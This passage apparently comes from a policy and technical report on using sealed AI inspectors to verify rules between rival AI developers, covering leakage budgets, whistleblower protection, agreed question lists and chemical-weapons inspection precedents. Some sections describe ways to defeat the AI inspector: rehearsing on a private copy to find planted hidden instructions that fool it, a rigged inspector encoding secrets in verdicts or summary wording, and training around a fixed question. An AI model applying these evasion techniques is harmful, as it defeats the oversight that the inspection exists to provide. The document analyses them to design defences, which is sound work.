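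The safest option is to give the inspector no internet access. The parties could load a library of papers and web pages into the sealed environment before the inspector sees A's files. The library would go out of date, but nobody outside could see what the inspector looked up.

### What B gives away by asking

If B asks whether A uses technique X, A learns that B has probably heard of X. Suppose A thought there was a 10% chance of this. If B knew about X, it would ask about it half the time, and if not, it would hit on the question by accident 1% of the time. After hearing the question, A should put the chance that B knows at

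(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

A may then look for the person who told B, or hide the evidence before the next inspection.

B's choice of what to inspect can also expose a source. Suppose A has 20 computing clusters and the inspector normally checks one at random each week. One of A's employees secretly tells B that cluster 14 is breaking the rule, and B has the inspector check cluster 14 that week. If A initially thought there was a 5% chance of such a report that week, seeing the check raises its estimate to 51%. If only four people knew about the breach, each now has about a 13% chance of being the source in A's eyes. If B inspected only after receiving reports, A would be certain that someone had informed B.

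Labour inspectors have the same problem. The International Labour Organisation's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947) forbids them to give an employer any hint that a visit followed a complaint, but the employer can guess from the timing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) argue in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* that an authority that relies on informants cannot respond fully to their reports, because the people accused could then tell who had informed and threaten the informants into silence.

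### Hiding a report in a sequence of inspections

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. An auditor watches *C* targets, which can be companies or parts of one, over *T* rounds. In each round, the auditor receives confidential reports and chooses one target to audit. An audit settles the reports about that target, so the target's report count goes back to zero.

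The attacker is the audited organisation. It knows how the auditor chooses, sees every choice, and may know about every report except the one in question. Let *R* be the history of reports with that report and *R*′ the same history without it. For every set *Q* of possible audit sequences, the guarantee requires

Pr(sequence in *Q*, given *R*) ≤ Pr(sequence in *Q*, given *R*′) + δ

and the same with *R* and *R*′ swapped. This is a form of differential privacy, which a later section defines in general. It means that any test for the report can detect a real one at most δ more often than it raises a false alarm. With δ = 0.10, an organisation that starts out undecided can guess correctly at most 55% of the time, however many rounds it watches. The protection weakens if one person files several reports. Five reports raise the limit for that person from 55% to 75%.

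An obvious method is *randomised response*, which statisticians developed for surveys on sensitive subjects. With probability *p*, the auditor picks a target at random; otherwise, it picks the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner proved that under their guarantee, this method beats purely random auditing by at most δ.

The proof considers the first round. If nobody has reported anything, each target has a 1/*C* chance of an audit. If one person has reported target 1, its chance becomes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*C*. The increase is

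(1 − *p*) × (1 − 1/*C*)

and the guarantee limits it to δ. But this same number is the method's advantage over random auditing in finding the most-reported target, in every round. With 50 targets and δ = 0.10, random auditing picks that target 2% of the time and randomised response at most 12%. This remains true even if one target has 100 reports and the others have none, because the method responds to a lead of 100 exactly as it does to a lead of one.

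Richter and Kusner therefore add noise to the counts rather than to the choice. The auditor keeps a noisy running count of the reports about each target since its last audit, and audits the target with the highest count. The noise hides the effect of adding or removing one report, but a large lead still stands out.

The difficulty is that a report stays in the count for many rounds. If the auditor drew independent noise for every count, a patient observer could average it out, so the noise would have to grow with √*T*. For 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.10, its standard deviation would be about 126 reports. Richter and Kusner instead use a counter that reuses its earlier noise. If *z*₁, *z*₂, … are independent random draws from a bell curve, the noise after *t* rounds is

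*z*ₜ + 0.5 *z*ₜ₋₁ + 0.375 *z*ₜ₋₂ + …

where the weights are *f*₀ = 1 and *f*ₖ = (1 − 1/(2*k*)) *f*ₖ₋₁. Successive counts share much of their noise, so averaging them removes less of it. Each draw needs a standard deviation of

σ = √(*f*₀² + … + *f*²ₜ₋₁, taken up to *t* = *T*) / (2κ)

where κ depends only on δ and is about 0.126 for δ = 0.10. This σ grows only with √log *T*, from 6.3 reports for 100 rounds to 7.2 for 1,000. The older draws add to the total, so a count that has run for 1,000 rounds without an audit has noise with a standard deviation of about 13 reports. That is still only a tenth of 126.

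The formulas give these chances of auditing the right target after 1,000 rounds, with 50 targets, δ = 0.10 and no reports about the other 49:

| Reports about the leading target | Noisy counts | Randomised response | Random auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | At most 12% | 2% |
| 16 | 18% | At most 12% | 2% |
| 32 | 58% | At most 12% | 2% |
| 64 | 99% | At most 12% | 2% |

In Richter and Kusner's simulations of single decisions, noisy counts also made far fewer mistakes as the lead grew, while randomised response hardly improved. They then simulated 1,000 rounds in which one target received an average of one report per round and 49 others received 0.2 each, and measured how many fewer reports the audited target had than the most-reported one. Averaged over 100 runs, noisy counts came close to an auditor that always picked the most-reported target, and randomised response did much worse.

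The simulations made randomised response slightly more random than necessary. It ignored the reports in 99.99% of rounds, although 99.8% would have satisfied the guarantee. This makes little difference, because the 12% limit applies to any version. A bigger weakness is that Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits. They also assume everyone can trust the auditor with the reports, which may not be true of rival states.

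The first row of the table shows the main drawback for B. B may have only one source inside A, and no method that meets the guarantee lets a single report raise the chance of a particular inspection by more than δ. With δ = 0.10, a tip about cluster 14 could raise the chance of a check that week from 5% to at most 15%. With δ = 0.5, the tip could raise the chance to 55%, but A could then guess correctly up to 75% of the time whether someone had reported the cluster. Noisy counts are more useful to a regulator that receives many reports about many companies.

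### Random checks as cover

B can act on a single tip with less risk to its source if it already makes many random checks. In the week of the tip, it includes cluster 14 in place of one of the random picks, so the number of checks stays the same. A still thinks there is a 5% chance of a report in any given week:

| Clusters checked each week, out of 20 | A's estimate that someone reported cluster 14, after a check there |
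|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% |

Five checks a week come to 260 a year, and at this rate only two or three of them would follow a tip. The others still deter cheating and may find breaches that nobody reported. The US Department of Labor already mixes the two kinds of inspection, investigating complaints but also selecting businesses and industries itself. According to the National Law Review, its investigators do not have to disclose what prompted an investigation.

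With an AI inspector, B may be able to check all 20 clusters every week. B would then no longer choose which clusters to check, so A could not learn anything from the choice. To protect A, the inspector could release a single verdict for all 20, which would leak at most 1 bit. But B would not learn which cluster was responsible for a breach, and false alarms would be more likely than with a single check. If each check wrongly reported a breach 1% of the time and the errors were independent, the combined verdict would be wrong in 18% of the weeks in which A complied.

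### Decoy questions

B can also hide a revealing question among others it does not care about. If B asks about ten techniques, including X, and all ten look equally likely to be the real target, A can give X only a 10% chance.

Jeong and colleagues tried to hide a research agent's real request by running invented requests, or decoys, alongside it. A language model scored how well the attacker had reconstructed the real request. One decoy cut the score from 0.415 to 0.19, but five reduced it only to 0.175. The attacker still recovered useful information, and every decoy added delay and network traffic.

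*SharedRequest* (2026) notes that the cost of hiding a prompt among decoys grows in proportion to the number sent. In an inspection, decoys also reveal more about A's secrets, because each one produces another true answer about them. Ten questions to Rowstron's prototype can leak up to 20 bits, compared with up to 2 for a single question. B could also claim that any intrusive question was a decoy.

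The decoys also have to look real. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) describes a way to test this for web searches by training a classifier to tell decoys from genuine queries. B could run the same test on its own questions before sending them.

B must also use the same decoys every time. Suppose it asks about X every week, along with nine decoys picked at random each week from a pool of 99 techniques. After three weeks, X will probably be the only technique that has appeared every time.

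### Hidden questions and A's right to approve them

A has to see each question before approving it, but B can still hide which approved question it asks. A would approve a list in advance, and B would send its choice to the inspector in encrypted form. The inspector would answer only that question, so the others would act as decoys without giving B any more answers. A would have to assume that B had chosen the most damaging question on the list.

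Rowstron's prototype would need changes to hide B's questions from A, because it currently records them in a log that A can decrypt after the session. The system could instead encrypt the questions for a group of trustees, or keep them sealed for a few years. Either change would make it harder for A to challenge a wrong verdict, because A would not know what B had asked.

A might also guess the question without using the log, if it can see which files the inspector opens or how long it works. These could differ between a question about cluster 14 and one about cluster 3. The inspector could avoid this by answering every question on the list each time and discarding all the answers except the one to B's question. At 45 seconds per question, a list of 100 would take 75 minutes.

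The list of questions has to be set before B needs it. If B asks A to add a question about technique X the week after a source mentions it, the request reveals as much as the question would have. B would therefore want a long list from the start, including many questions it may never ask, while A has good reason to keep the list short.

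## Agreeing in advance on what may be asked

An *agreed question set* is a list of questions that both parties approve before the inspector sees any data. With a fixed list, B cannot choose a question based on earlier answers. B's five questions about A's rewards followed one path through a tree of 31 possible questions: one first question, two possible second questions, then four, eight and sixteen. To be sure of learning as much from a fixed list, B might have to include all 31, and A would probably notice that the list mapped out its reward methods.

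A fixed list can still be dangerous, as the ten prepared questions about A's design choices showed. Being able to study the list before consenting to it protects A.

A set of *K* yes-or-no questions has at most 2ᴷ possible transcripts, or complete sets of answers. For five questions, A can go through all 32 and work out what B would know about each secret after each one. For 20 questions there are about a million, which a computer can check if A can sort the possible codebases into a manageable number of types. A doesn't need to check partial transcripts, because B's estimate after a few answers is an average over the complete transcripts still possible. If no complete transcript would make B more than 60% sure of a secret, no partial one would either.

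A should judge the list by every transcript it could produce, including those that A's real files rule out. If A considered only the transcripts its files allow, rejecting the list could reveal something about those files to B, just as refusing to answer a question can.

### Harmless questions that reveal a secret together

Suppose A rewards each of its models either with a grader (another model that scores its actions) or with fixed tests. A wants to hide which method it uses for its next model. B thinks all four combinations in the table are equally likely and proposes two questions:

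| Current model | Next model | "Did the current model have a grader?" | "Has A changed its method since?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Grader | Yes | No |
| Grader | Fixed tests | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed tests | Grader | No | Yes |
| Fixed tests | Fixed tests | No | No |

Either answer alone leaves two rows, one with a grader for the next model and one without, so B learns 0 bits about the secret, which is the next model's method. The two answers together leave a single row, so B learns the full bit.

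A therefore has to approve the list as a whole, because three questions can together reveal a secret even if every pair of them is harmless. A also has to account for what B already knows. If B learned last year that the current model had a grader, the second question alone is now enough to reveal the secret.

### A plan that both parties sign

*Auditor in a box* turns this kind of agreement into a document that a computer can execute, called a plan. The plan names the inputs, steps and outputs. Each step is either code, which both parties sign word for word, or a call to a particular open model with written rules it must follow. Both parties send encrypted data to a trusted execution environment, which runs only the signed plan. Neither party can change the plan without the other's signature.

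A plan for the weekly check between A and B might look like this:

1. Take in A's training code, reward settings and logs from the past week.
2. Have the named model answer the agreed question about training on visible reasoning.
3. Release "compliant" if the model answered with exactly that word, and "not compliant" in every other case.

The last step is ordinary code, so the verdict leaks at most one bit, whatever the model does. An error counts as an accusation, not as a third answer. The limit applies to each run, so the plan also has to specify how often the check runs.

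The companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), applies the design to AI companies and their customers. An AI company may want to search its customers' conversations for misuse, including patterns that only become visible across many messages. Some customers want the company to keep no conversations, partly because they cannot tell whether it is searching for bioweapons or for political opinions. Under the proposed scheme, the company stores the conversations in encrypted form, and only the trusted environment can read them. When the company submits a question, an input check compares it with a scope that both sides have signed and blocks it from running if it falls outside that scope.

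In a worked example, a user uploads her chat messages and the company may ask only what share of them concerns work. Before releasing the counts, the system searches the output for personal details and applies a minimum group size of three.

A signed scope gives weaker protection than a signed list of questions, because the company can still choose its questions one after another as long as each fits the scope. All five of B's questions about A's rewards would probably fit a scope such as "whether rewards depend on visible reasoning". Checking whether a question fits also relies on a model's judgment. Rivals such as A and B would do better to sign the exact wording of every question.

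### Appeals and the public ledger

If the inspector wrongly flags A, some fact must exist that would clear it, and A has good reason to produce that fact. *Auditor in a box* gives A a limited time to do so. A can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling that triggered the flag, and have the system run the check again. Or A can propose a second question whose answer explains the flag, for example by showing that what looks like a public figure's name is an internal product name. The system evaluates both inside the trusted environment, using signed prompts. With a good appeals process, the parties can use a more sensitive inspector, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

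But appeals bring back adaptive questions, since a dishonest developer could submit one small change after another until its code passed. The proposed remedy is a public, append-only ledger of every rejected query and every appeal, whether it succeeds or fails. Each successful appeal also gets a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Someone probing the inspector would leave a long trail of failed appeals, while an honest developer's ledger would show an occasional appeal that succeeded at once.

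The ledger only helps detect probing of the official system. Since the model is open, A can run a private copy, try thousands of changes and submit only the one that works. *Auditor in a box* describes this problem for hidden instructions planted in the data and proposes two defences. The plan can list several models, with one chosen at random for each run, so a trick that works on two models out of five fails 60% of the time. Each party can also add a secret filter that looks for such tricks. However, B could design its filter to raise an alarm whenever A's files contain technique X, so the filter's output has to count towards what B learns.

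Appeals can also reveal secrets that the original question did not cover. Suppose the inspector flags A because a reward depends on a file that looks like reasoning text but contains command output. To clear itself, A has to show what the file is, and B learns something about A's rewards. The ledger's summaries also pose a risk because the model that writes them could hide a message in the wording. The parties could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance on the permitted appeal questions and replacing the summaries with a short list of fixed phrases.

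*Auditor in a box* includes a working prototype with published code. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real confidential hardware, and outsiders can check that the running program matches the published one. A tool for comparing prompts shows how often each misses a violation or raises a false alarm. But the demonstration does not protect its users' data, since anyone can sign in as both parties, and a restart may erase the plans. Nobody with an interest in breaking the system has tried to do so. The prototype shows that two parties can write and run a joint plan, but it is little evidence that the plan would work between rivals.

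### Chemical tests that report only what is on a list

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, have used a similar system since the 2000s. They visit commercial plants and may test samples for undeclared chemicals on the treaty's control lists, called schedules. Their main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records a characteristic pattern for each. Anyone who studies the full results can also identify chemicals unrelated to the treaty, including trade secrets.

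This risk was critical to whether the United States and many other countries would accept the treaty, according to NIST, the US standards institute. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* quotes the treaty's preparatory commission's requirement that the equipment record relevant chemicals and suppress everything else. In 1995, Steve Stein of NIST began developing software that compares each component with a library of weapons agents and their ingredients and reports only the matches.

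Each entry in the library amounts to an agreed question, "Is this chemical in the sample?" The treaty's Executive Council, made up of member states, approves the entries before inspectors use them. By about 2014, the library covered over 5,000 compounds, according to the OPCW. In "blinded" mode, inspectors see only matches with this library, while in "open" mode they can also use much larger commercial libraries to identify what they find.

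OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) covers the first 13 of these inspections at plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses. Inspectors used open mode in 11 and blinded mode in two. OPCW inferred that most of the inspected states no longer feared for their secrets and accepted its argument that open mode helps resolve unclear results. There is therefore less direct experience with blinded mode than its reputation as a precedent suggests.

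The list had gaps from the start. At one of the 13 inspections, the database lacked three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals that the plant had openly declared, so a blinded test could not have reported them. No list can be complete, because some entries in the schedules describe whole families of chemicals. Blum and Mamidanna (2014) point out in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that one such entry covers an infinite number of chemicals.

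False alarms were common too. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) reproduces a US diplomatic cable containing the organisation's answers to American questions. By then, 11 of 18 inspections had produced matches with the database, and ten of those 11 included false positives. The inspectors resolved eight of the ten cases by studying the measurements more closely. In the other two, they needed a commercial library and the inspected state's permission to use it.

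At that time, inspectors working in blinded mode had to reinstall the computer's hard drive and analyse the sample again to consult a commercial library. OPCW's *New Features in Sampling and Analysis During Schedule 2 Inspections* (2009) describes a more flexible rule, under which inspectors can look up a compound in the commercial library only if the inspected state agrees and the compound has already matched the agreed database. A and B could similarly allow a few agreed follow-up questions, but only about whatever triggered a "not compliant" verdict.

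The comparison is imperfect because the chemical software checks whether a pattern fits a library entry closely enough, while an AI inspector has to judge what a piece of code is for. Chemical inspectors also walk around the plant and read its records, so they have other ways to notice what the software leaves out.

### Violations that nobody foresaw

The main objection to a fixed list of questions is that it catches only the violations its writers thought of. Suppose A and B agree on the question "Does any reward depend on the visible reasoning?" A could leave its rewards unchanged but discard every training example whose reasoning looks suspicious, then train the model to imitate the rest. This would teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, as such a reward could, but the inspector would still truthfully answer "no".

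With a fixed list, A also knows exactly what to rehearse on its own copy of the model. Chemical plants have a milder version of this advantage. They get at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, according to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), and five days' notice if inspectors plan to take samples, according to the OPCW.

The parties could renegotiate the list regularly, but the chemical treaty shows how slow this can be. In November 2019, its members agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules, as UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) recounts. Attackers had used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury the year before. Members had not added any chemicals since the treaty took effect over two decades earlier, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to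 add Novichok agents to list*.

The analytical database grows faster, but it also has a backlog. In 2025, experts were reviewing about 350 data sets on unscheduled chemicals that they had already evaluated but not yet sent to the Executive Council (OPCW, 2025). OPCW's *Verification* (2015) attributes delays in sampling and analysis more to member states' reluctance to accept and pay for new methods and reference data than to scientific obstacles.

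AI developers change their methods much faster than that. If A and B revised their list once a year, a new kind of violation would go unchecked for six months on average, even if someone thought of the right question immediately. Each new question would also need checking against all the answers B had already received.

### Human auditors who write new questions

*Auditor in a box* proposes that an independent auditor visit the developer periodically. The auditor reads the developer's data and part of its code, decides what is worth asking, and turns those questions into an automatic check that might release one bit a week. On later visits, the auditor confirms that the checks still cover the systems the developer actually uses and looks for new questions. METR has already placed one of its testers inside Anthropic, which suggests that some developers would accept such visits.

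The weekly check can show that the code it reads follows the rule, but no set of questions can show on its own that A has no other training code elsewhere. A visiting auditor with wide access has a better chance of finding any such code. The auditor will also remember A's secrets, so visits work best if A trusts the auditor more than it trusts B.

The new questions can leak secrets as well. If an auditor returns from A and proposes a question about graders that score individual actions, B will guess what the auditor saw at A. The auditor could visit both companies before proposing anything, word each question broadly and apply it to both. B would then know that at least one company's code had prompted the question, and whether its own had. This hides very little with only two companies, but it would hide much more with ten.

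The chemical treaty does not limit inspectors to the fixed list when suspicions are serious. According to the OPCW, inspectors investigating an alleged chemical attack may look for any chemical, including those missing from the database. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, with only 12 hours' notice, but the UK National Authority notes that no state has ever done so. A and B could agree on a similar exception, though they should not count on anyone being willing to use it.

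### Random questions from a large pool

The parties could also approve a large pool of questions and draw a few at random for each inspection. Chemical inspections already use random choice to protect secrets. A plant that wants to limit access can let the inspectors pick one building, filing cabinet or set of documents to examine. The UK National Authority calls this "Random Selective Access". Cankaya's random checks of computer records work in much the same way.

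Suppose A and B approve 200 questions and the inspector answers five each week. If four of the 200 answers would reveal a violation, the inspector has about a 10% chance of catching it in any one week, a 64% chance within ten weeks and over 99% within a year. These figures assume that the inspector answers correctly and the violation continues. A would have to prepare for all 200 questions to be safe.

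Neither party should control the draw. If B chose the questions, it could adapt them to earlier answers again, and if A chose, it could avoid the awkward ones. They could each publish a hash of a secret number, then reveal both numbers and use the sum to select the questions. The hashes stop either party from changing its number after seeing the other's.

A larger pool makes it harder for A to know what it is agreeing to. There are about 2.5 billion ways to draw five questions from 200, and each draw has up to 32 possible transcripts. Over a year, B would receive answers to about 146 different questions from the pool. A would have to approve all 200 questions as a single set, which has far too many possible transcripts for anyone to examine one by one. A could leave out questions that touch on its most sensitive secrets, but those may be the ones that would reveal a violation.

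### Vetoes that both sides can see

A might accept a larger pool of questions if it could veto a few later. The chemical treaty gives inspected states a similar right. According to the OPCW, they may restrict equipment to protect secrets as long as they still demonstrate compliance.

The UK National Authority warns companies that routinely using this right to restrict access will arouse suspicion and lead to more requests for information. If inspectors cannot get enough access to rule out production of the most dangerous chemicals, they may record an "uncertainty". This happens very rarely, but it suggests to every other member that the inspected state is breaking the treaty. In the UK, a company that withholds access can also face prosecution.

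A public record of A's vetoes would discourage A from using them freely, but B would also learn from each veto which subjects are sensitive, just as it does from a refusal. A could veto some harmless questions as cover, but extra vetoes are dangerous for B. If A could veto ten of the 200 questions, it could remove all four that would reveal its violation. With only two vetoes, at least two of the four would remain, and the inspector would still have about a 5% chance of catching the violation each week.

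## Query budgets and the chance of catching a violation

A and B also have to agree on how many answers B gets. A tight *query budget* protects A's secrets, but B may run out of questions before it finds a violation.

### Forty questions per session

Rowstron suggests a budget of about 40 questions per session. Each reply is one of four permitted answers, so it can carry at most 2 bits. A session of 40 questions can therefore leak at most 80 bits, the figure used in the earlier comparison of secrets.

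Rowstron's audits show how tight this budget is. The 21 audits with the right paper took 799 questions, an average of 38 each, ranging from 23 to 54. Seven took more than 40, so a strict limit of 40 for the whole audit would have cut them short. They include two of the four audits that found something missing. The ALPS audit took 52 questions, and the audit of Sarathi-Serve, a system for running language models, took 54. Four cases are too few to prove much, but an inspector that finds something odd will probably need to ask more questions about it as the budget runs low.

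Rowstron also argues that the limit makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This is true of a single session, but we saw that seven sessions are enough if A never changes the key. Six would do, because 240 true-or-false answers leave only 65,536 keys to try. A rigged inspector that used all four answers as a code would need three sessions.

The right budget depends on the secret. Yuan and colleagues recommend choosing it according to the risk of a correct guess that the owner accepts. With min-entropy leakage, this gives

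Budget in bits = log₂ (acceptable chance of a correct guess / chance before the inspection)

| Secret | Chance beforehand | Acceptable chance | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 256-bit key | 1 in 2²⁵⁶ | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 128 bits |
| Which of 1,024 techniques A uses | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 | 3.4 bits |
| Whether A's next large run has begun | 50% | 60% | 0.26 bits |

One yes-or-no answer can reveal a full bit, so only a budget of zero can protect the secret in the last row. A has to keep questions that touch on that secret off the agreed list.

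### Counting over the life of the agreement

Weekly sessions of 40 questions produce 2,080 answers a year, which can carry 4,160 bits. A can replace its keys but not its research results, so the budget has to cover the full length of the agreement.

A query budget also has to cover every party that asks, since rivals can pool their answers. Separate budgets can fail even if nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a planned web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their ads work. The standard gave each advertiser its own differential privacy budget. But people's behaviour on the web depends partly on what other advertisers have already learned about them, so one advertiser's results can reveal more about a person than its budget should allow.

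Something similar could happen to A. If an inspection for a third developer, C, leads A to rewrite its reward code, B's next verdict on that code partly reflects what C found. A limit in bits is more robust to this than the advertisers' privacy guarantee, because B can never learn more than its own answers can carry. A still needs a single limit on the total bits that all its rivals receive.

When parties share a budget, one of them can use it up. On the web, an attacker could set up many sites that exhaust people's budgets and prevent honest advertisers from measuring anything. In an inspection, an ally of A could use up the year's questions on trivia just before A breaks the rule. Tholoniat and colleagues limit how much of the budget each site can consume and tie those limits to real user actions, so an attacker gains little by adding fake sites. The draft standard has adopted their method.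 A handful of developers or states could instead reserve a fixed share for each party, such as 25 answers a year for each of four rivals. B then couldn't infer from a refusal how many questions C had asked.

The count itself needs protection. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) point out that trusted hardware does not guarantee that a program is using the latest version of its stored data. Whoever runs the machine may be able to restore an old copy in which the budget is still unspent, which is called a rollback attack. An earlier defence let the program repeat a computation but withheld the result. Kirschte and colleagues found that an attacker could still learn something by timing each repetition, so their system blocks the repetition before it starts. In Rowstron's protocol, A can also keep its own count, because it signs a ticket stating the question limit for each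 session and countersigns every verdict together with the question's number. It can then refuse to sign another ticket once the budget is spent.

### How many checks catch a violation

Suppose a share *p* of A's records break the rule and the inspector checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a 1 − *p* chance of landing on a record that complies. All *n* checks do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives

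Chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a violation rate of 0.1%, Cankaya calculates a 26% chance of catching a violation with 300 checks, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. At a violation rate of *p*, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* checks, however many records A has. Frequent violations are much easier to catch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers an AI provider that has tampered with 100 of the 1,000 blocks in a computation. A customer who checks ten blocks has about a 65% chance of noticing.

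Even a low violation rate can mean many violations. Cankaya considers 200,000 AI chips that serve 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random checks in a day find nothing wrong, the asking party can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.028%, but 0.028% of 17 billion is almost 5 million requests. Cankaya leaves open how much covert activity would matter, which surely depends on the rule. Five million forbidden requests might be tolerable under a limit on total computing but disastrous under a ban on designing weapons.

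The formula assumes that the inspector recognizes every violation it sees. If it recognizes only a share *d* of them, *p* becomes *d* × *p*. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to plan tests of whether an AI company secretly serves its customers a cheaper model than the one they pay for. In its example, the company cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of those. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of catching a violation, so the auditor again needs about 3,000 checks.

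This works only if the inspector's misses are independent. If A has found a disguise that fools the inspector every time, *d* is zero and extra checks are useless.

Random checks are also bad at finding a single violation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers inspections of satellites that might carry nuclear warheads. If inspectors examine a fraction *f* of the satellites and recognize a warhead with probability κ, the chance that they miss all *D* warheads is about (1 − κ*f*)ᴰ. If they examine a tenth of the satellites and recognize warheads 90% of the time, they have a 61% chance of finding at least one of ten warheads, but only a 9% chance of finding a lone one. A single forbidden training run is as hard to find as the lone warhead. An AI inspector can avoid this problem by reading everything, as it does in the weekly check between A and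 B.

### Many checks, one answer

Examining more material improves an inspector's chance of catching a violation, and it doesn't increase leakage unless the inspector also releases more. In Rowstron's audit of ALPS, the inspector made 888 requests to list, read or search files but released only 52 one-word answers.

If the inspector checks 3,000 records and reports only whether it found any violation, the verdict can leak at most 1 bit, compared with up to 3,000 bits if it released a verdict for each record. B still has the same 95% chance of learning that there is a violation when 0.1% of records contain one.

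| What the inspector does | Most it can leak | Chance that B hears of a 0.1% violation rate | What B learns about location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one record and gives a verdict | 1 bit | 0.1% | The exact record |
| Checks 3,000 and gives one combined verdict | 1 bit | 95% | Nothing |
| Checks 3,000 and reports the first violation | 11.6 bits | 95% | One violation |
| Checks 3,000 and gives a verdict for each group of 100 | 30 bits | 95% | Which groups contain violations |
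| Checks 3,000 and gives a verdict for each record | 3,000 bits | 95% | Every violation it found |

Combined verdicts could also reduce how much Rowstron's audits can leak. At present, the asking party's agent splits five broad questions into about 38 narrow ones and sees every answer, which can leak up to 76 bits. If the inspector split the questions itself and released only the five broad answers, the limit would fall to 10 bits. But the asking party would have to trust the inspector to choose good narrow questions. The asking party also wouldn't have learned that ALPS was missing its kernel changes, only that the code did not fully match the paper.

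Like any one-word answer, a combined verdict doesn't give the cause, so A has little basis for an appeal. It also doesn't show which of the 3,000 records was at fault. The inspector could send A the record's number in an encrypted message without using any of the leakage budget, though a cheat could learn from it, as from a sealed report. Cankaya would let the inspector release the hashes of suspicious records to both sides. A can use a hash to find the record, but B can't learn the record's contents from it. Identifying one of 3,000 records this way uses up to 11.6 bits.

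### Stopping at the first violation

B may prefer to choose its questions one at a time and see each answer. A can allow this at little risk if the session ends at the first "not compliant". With *K* questions, B can then see only *K* + 1 different transcripts, because the first violation comes at one of the *K* questions or not at all. The session can therefore leak at most log₂ (*K* + 1) bits. For 1,000 questions this is about 10 bits, compared with up to 1,000 bits if the session continued after a violation.

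Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a more general version for another purpose. They wanted to stop data analysts from fooling themselves by testing too many ideas on the same data. Their method, SparseValidate, sets one budget for questions and another for positive answers, and stops when either runs out. If the session ends after *V* answers of "not compliant", the number of possible transcripts is C(*K*, 0) + C(*K*, 1) + … + C(*K*, *V*), the same sum we used for deliberate faults. For 1,000 questions, the limits are:

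| "Not compliant" answers before the session ends | Most the session can leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits |
| 2 | 19 bits |
| 3 | 27 bits |
| 10 | 78 bits |
| No limit | 1,000 bits |

Even if the session continues until the tenth violation, 1,000 questions can leak slightly less than Rowstron's 40.

The rule prevents B's best attack, which is to halve its list of possible techniques with each question. Each such question has an even chance of ending the session, so B gets only two answers on average. B can still name 1,000 techniques one at a time until it reaches the one A uses. Ten bits are enough to identify one technique among 1,000, so the parties still need to agree on the questions.

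Every answer except "compliant" must end the session. If "unsure" and "error" also end it, there are 3*K* + 1 possible transcripts, and the limit for 1,000 questions rises to 11.6 bits. The parties must also count violations over the whole agreement, because otherwise B could start a new session after each stop and learn up to 10 more bits.

A cheating developer could exploit the rule by planting a trivial violation where B is likely to look first. The session would end before B reached the serious violation, and A would face only the penalty for the trivial one. To counter this, the parties could start with questions about the most serious violations or let the session continue through a few violations, with the tradeoff shown in the table.

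### The worst case and the average

All these limits count what the answers could carry in the worst case. By that standard, even the weekly verdict between A and B looks dangerous. Over five years it can carry 260 bits, more than a 256-bit key. An honest verdict reveals far less. If B expects "not compliant" in 1% of weeks, the Shannon leakage per verdict is

0.01 × log₂ (1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂ (1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

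This comes to about 4 bits a year and 21 bits over five years. If the verdict depends only on whether A kept the rule, all of this is information the parties agreed to disclose.

A cannot rely on the average alone, because a rigged inspector could base each verdict on one of A's secrets and leak a full bit every week. But it would have to accuse A about half the time, and A would notice. The parties can therefore limit the number of accusations, for example by suspending and investigating the inspector after five "not compliant" verdicts. Over 260 weeks, there are about 9.7 billion ways to place up to five accusations, so the verdicts can leak at most about 33 bits.

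This leaves room for follow-up questions. If B can ask ten agreed yes-or-no questions about the cause of each accusation, the five-year limit rises by 50 bits to 83. Rowstron's budget allows almost that many bits in one session.

### What a cheat weighs

B may be able to deter A with less than a 95% chance of catching a violation. Under a rule Cankaya takes from cryptography, a party that wants to stay undetected is deterred if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If cheating would gain A $40 million and getting caught would cost it $200 million, any chance above 20% is enough. At a violation rate of 0.1%, B needs 224 random checks to exceed 20%, compared with 3,000 to reach 95%.

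But the penalty has to be credible. If A has an even chance of escaping punishment by calling its breach an accident, the expected penalty halves, and B needs a 40% chance of detection, or 511 checks. A bare combined verdict makes this excuse easier because it doesn't identify the cause.

More checks also do little good if another violation is easier to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest check. Suppose the inspector would catch 95% of violations in A's declared code, but B has only a 10% chance of finding a secret computing cluster. Extra questions about the declared code would then leak more of A's secrets and hardly deter A.

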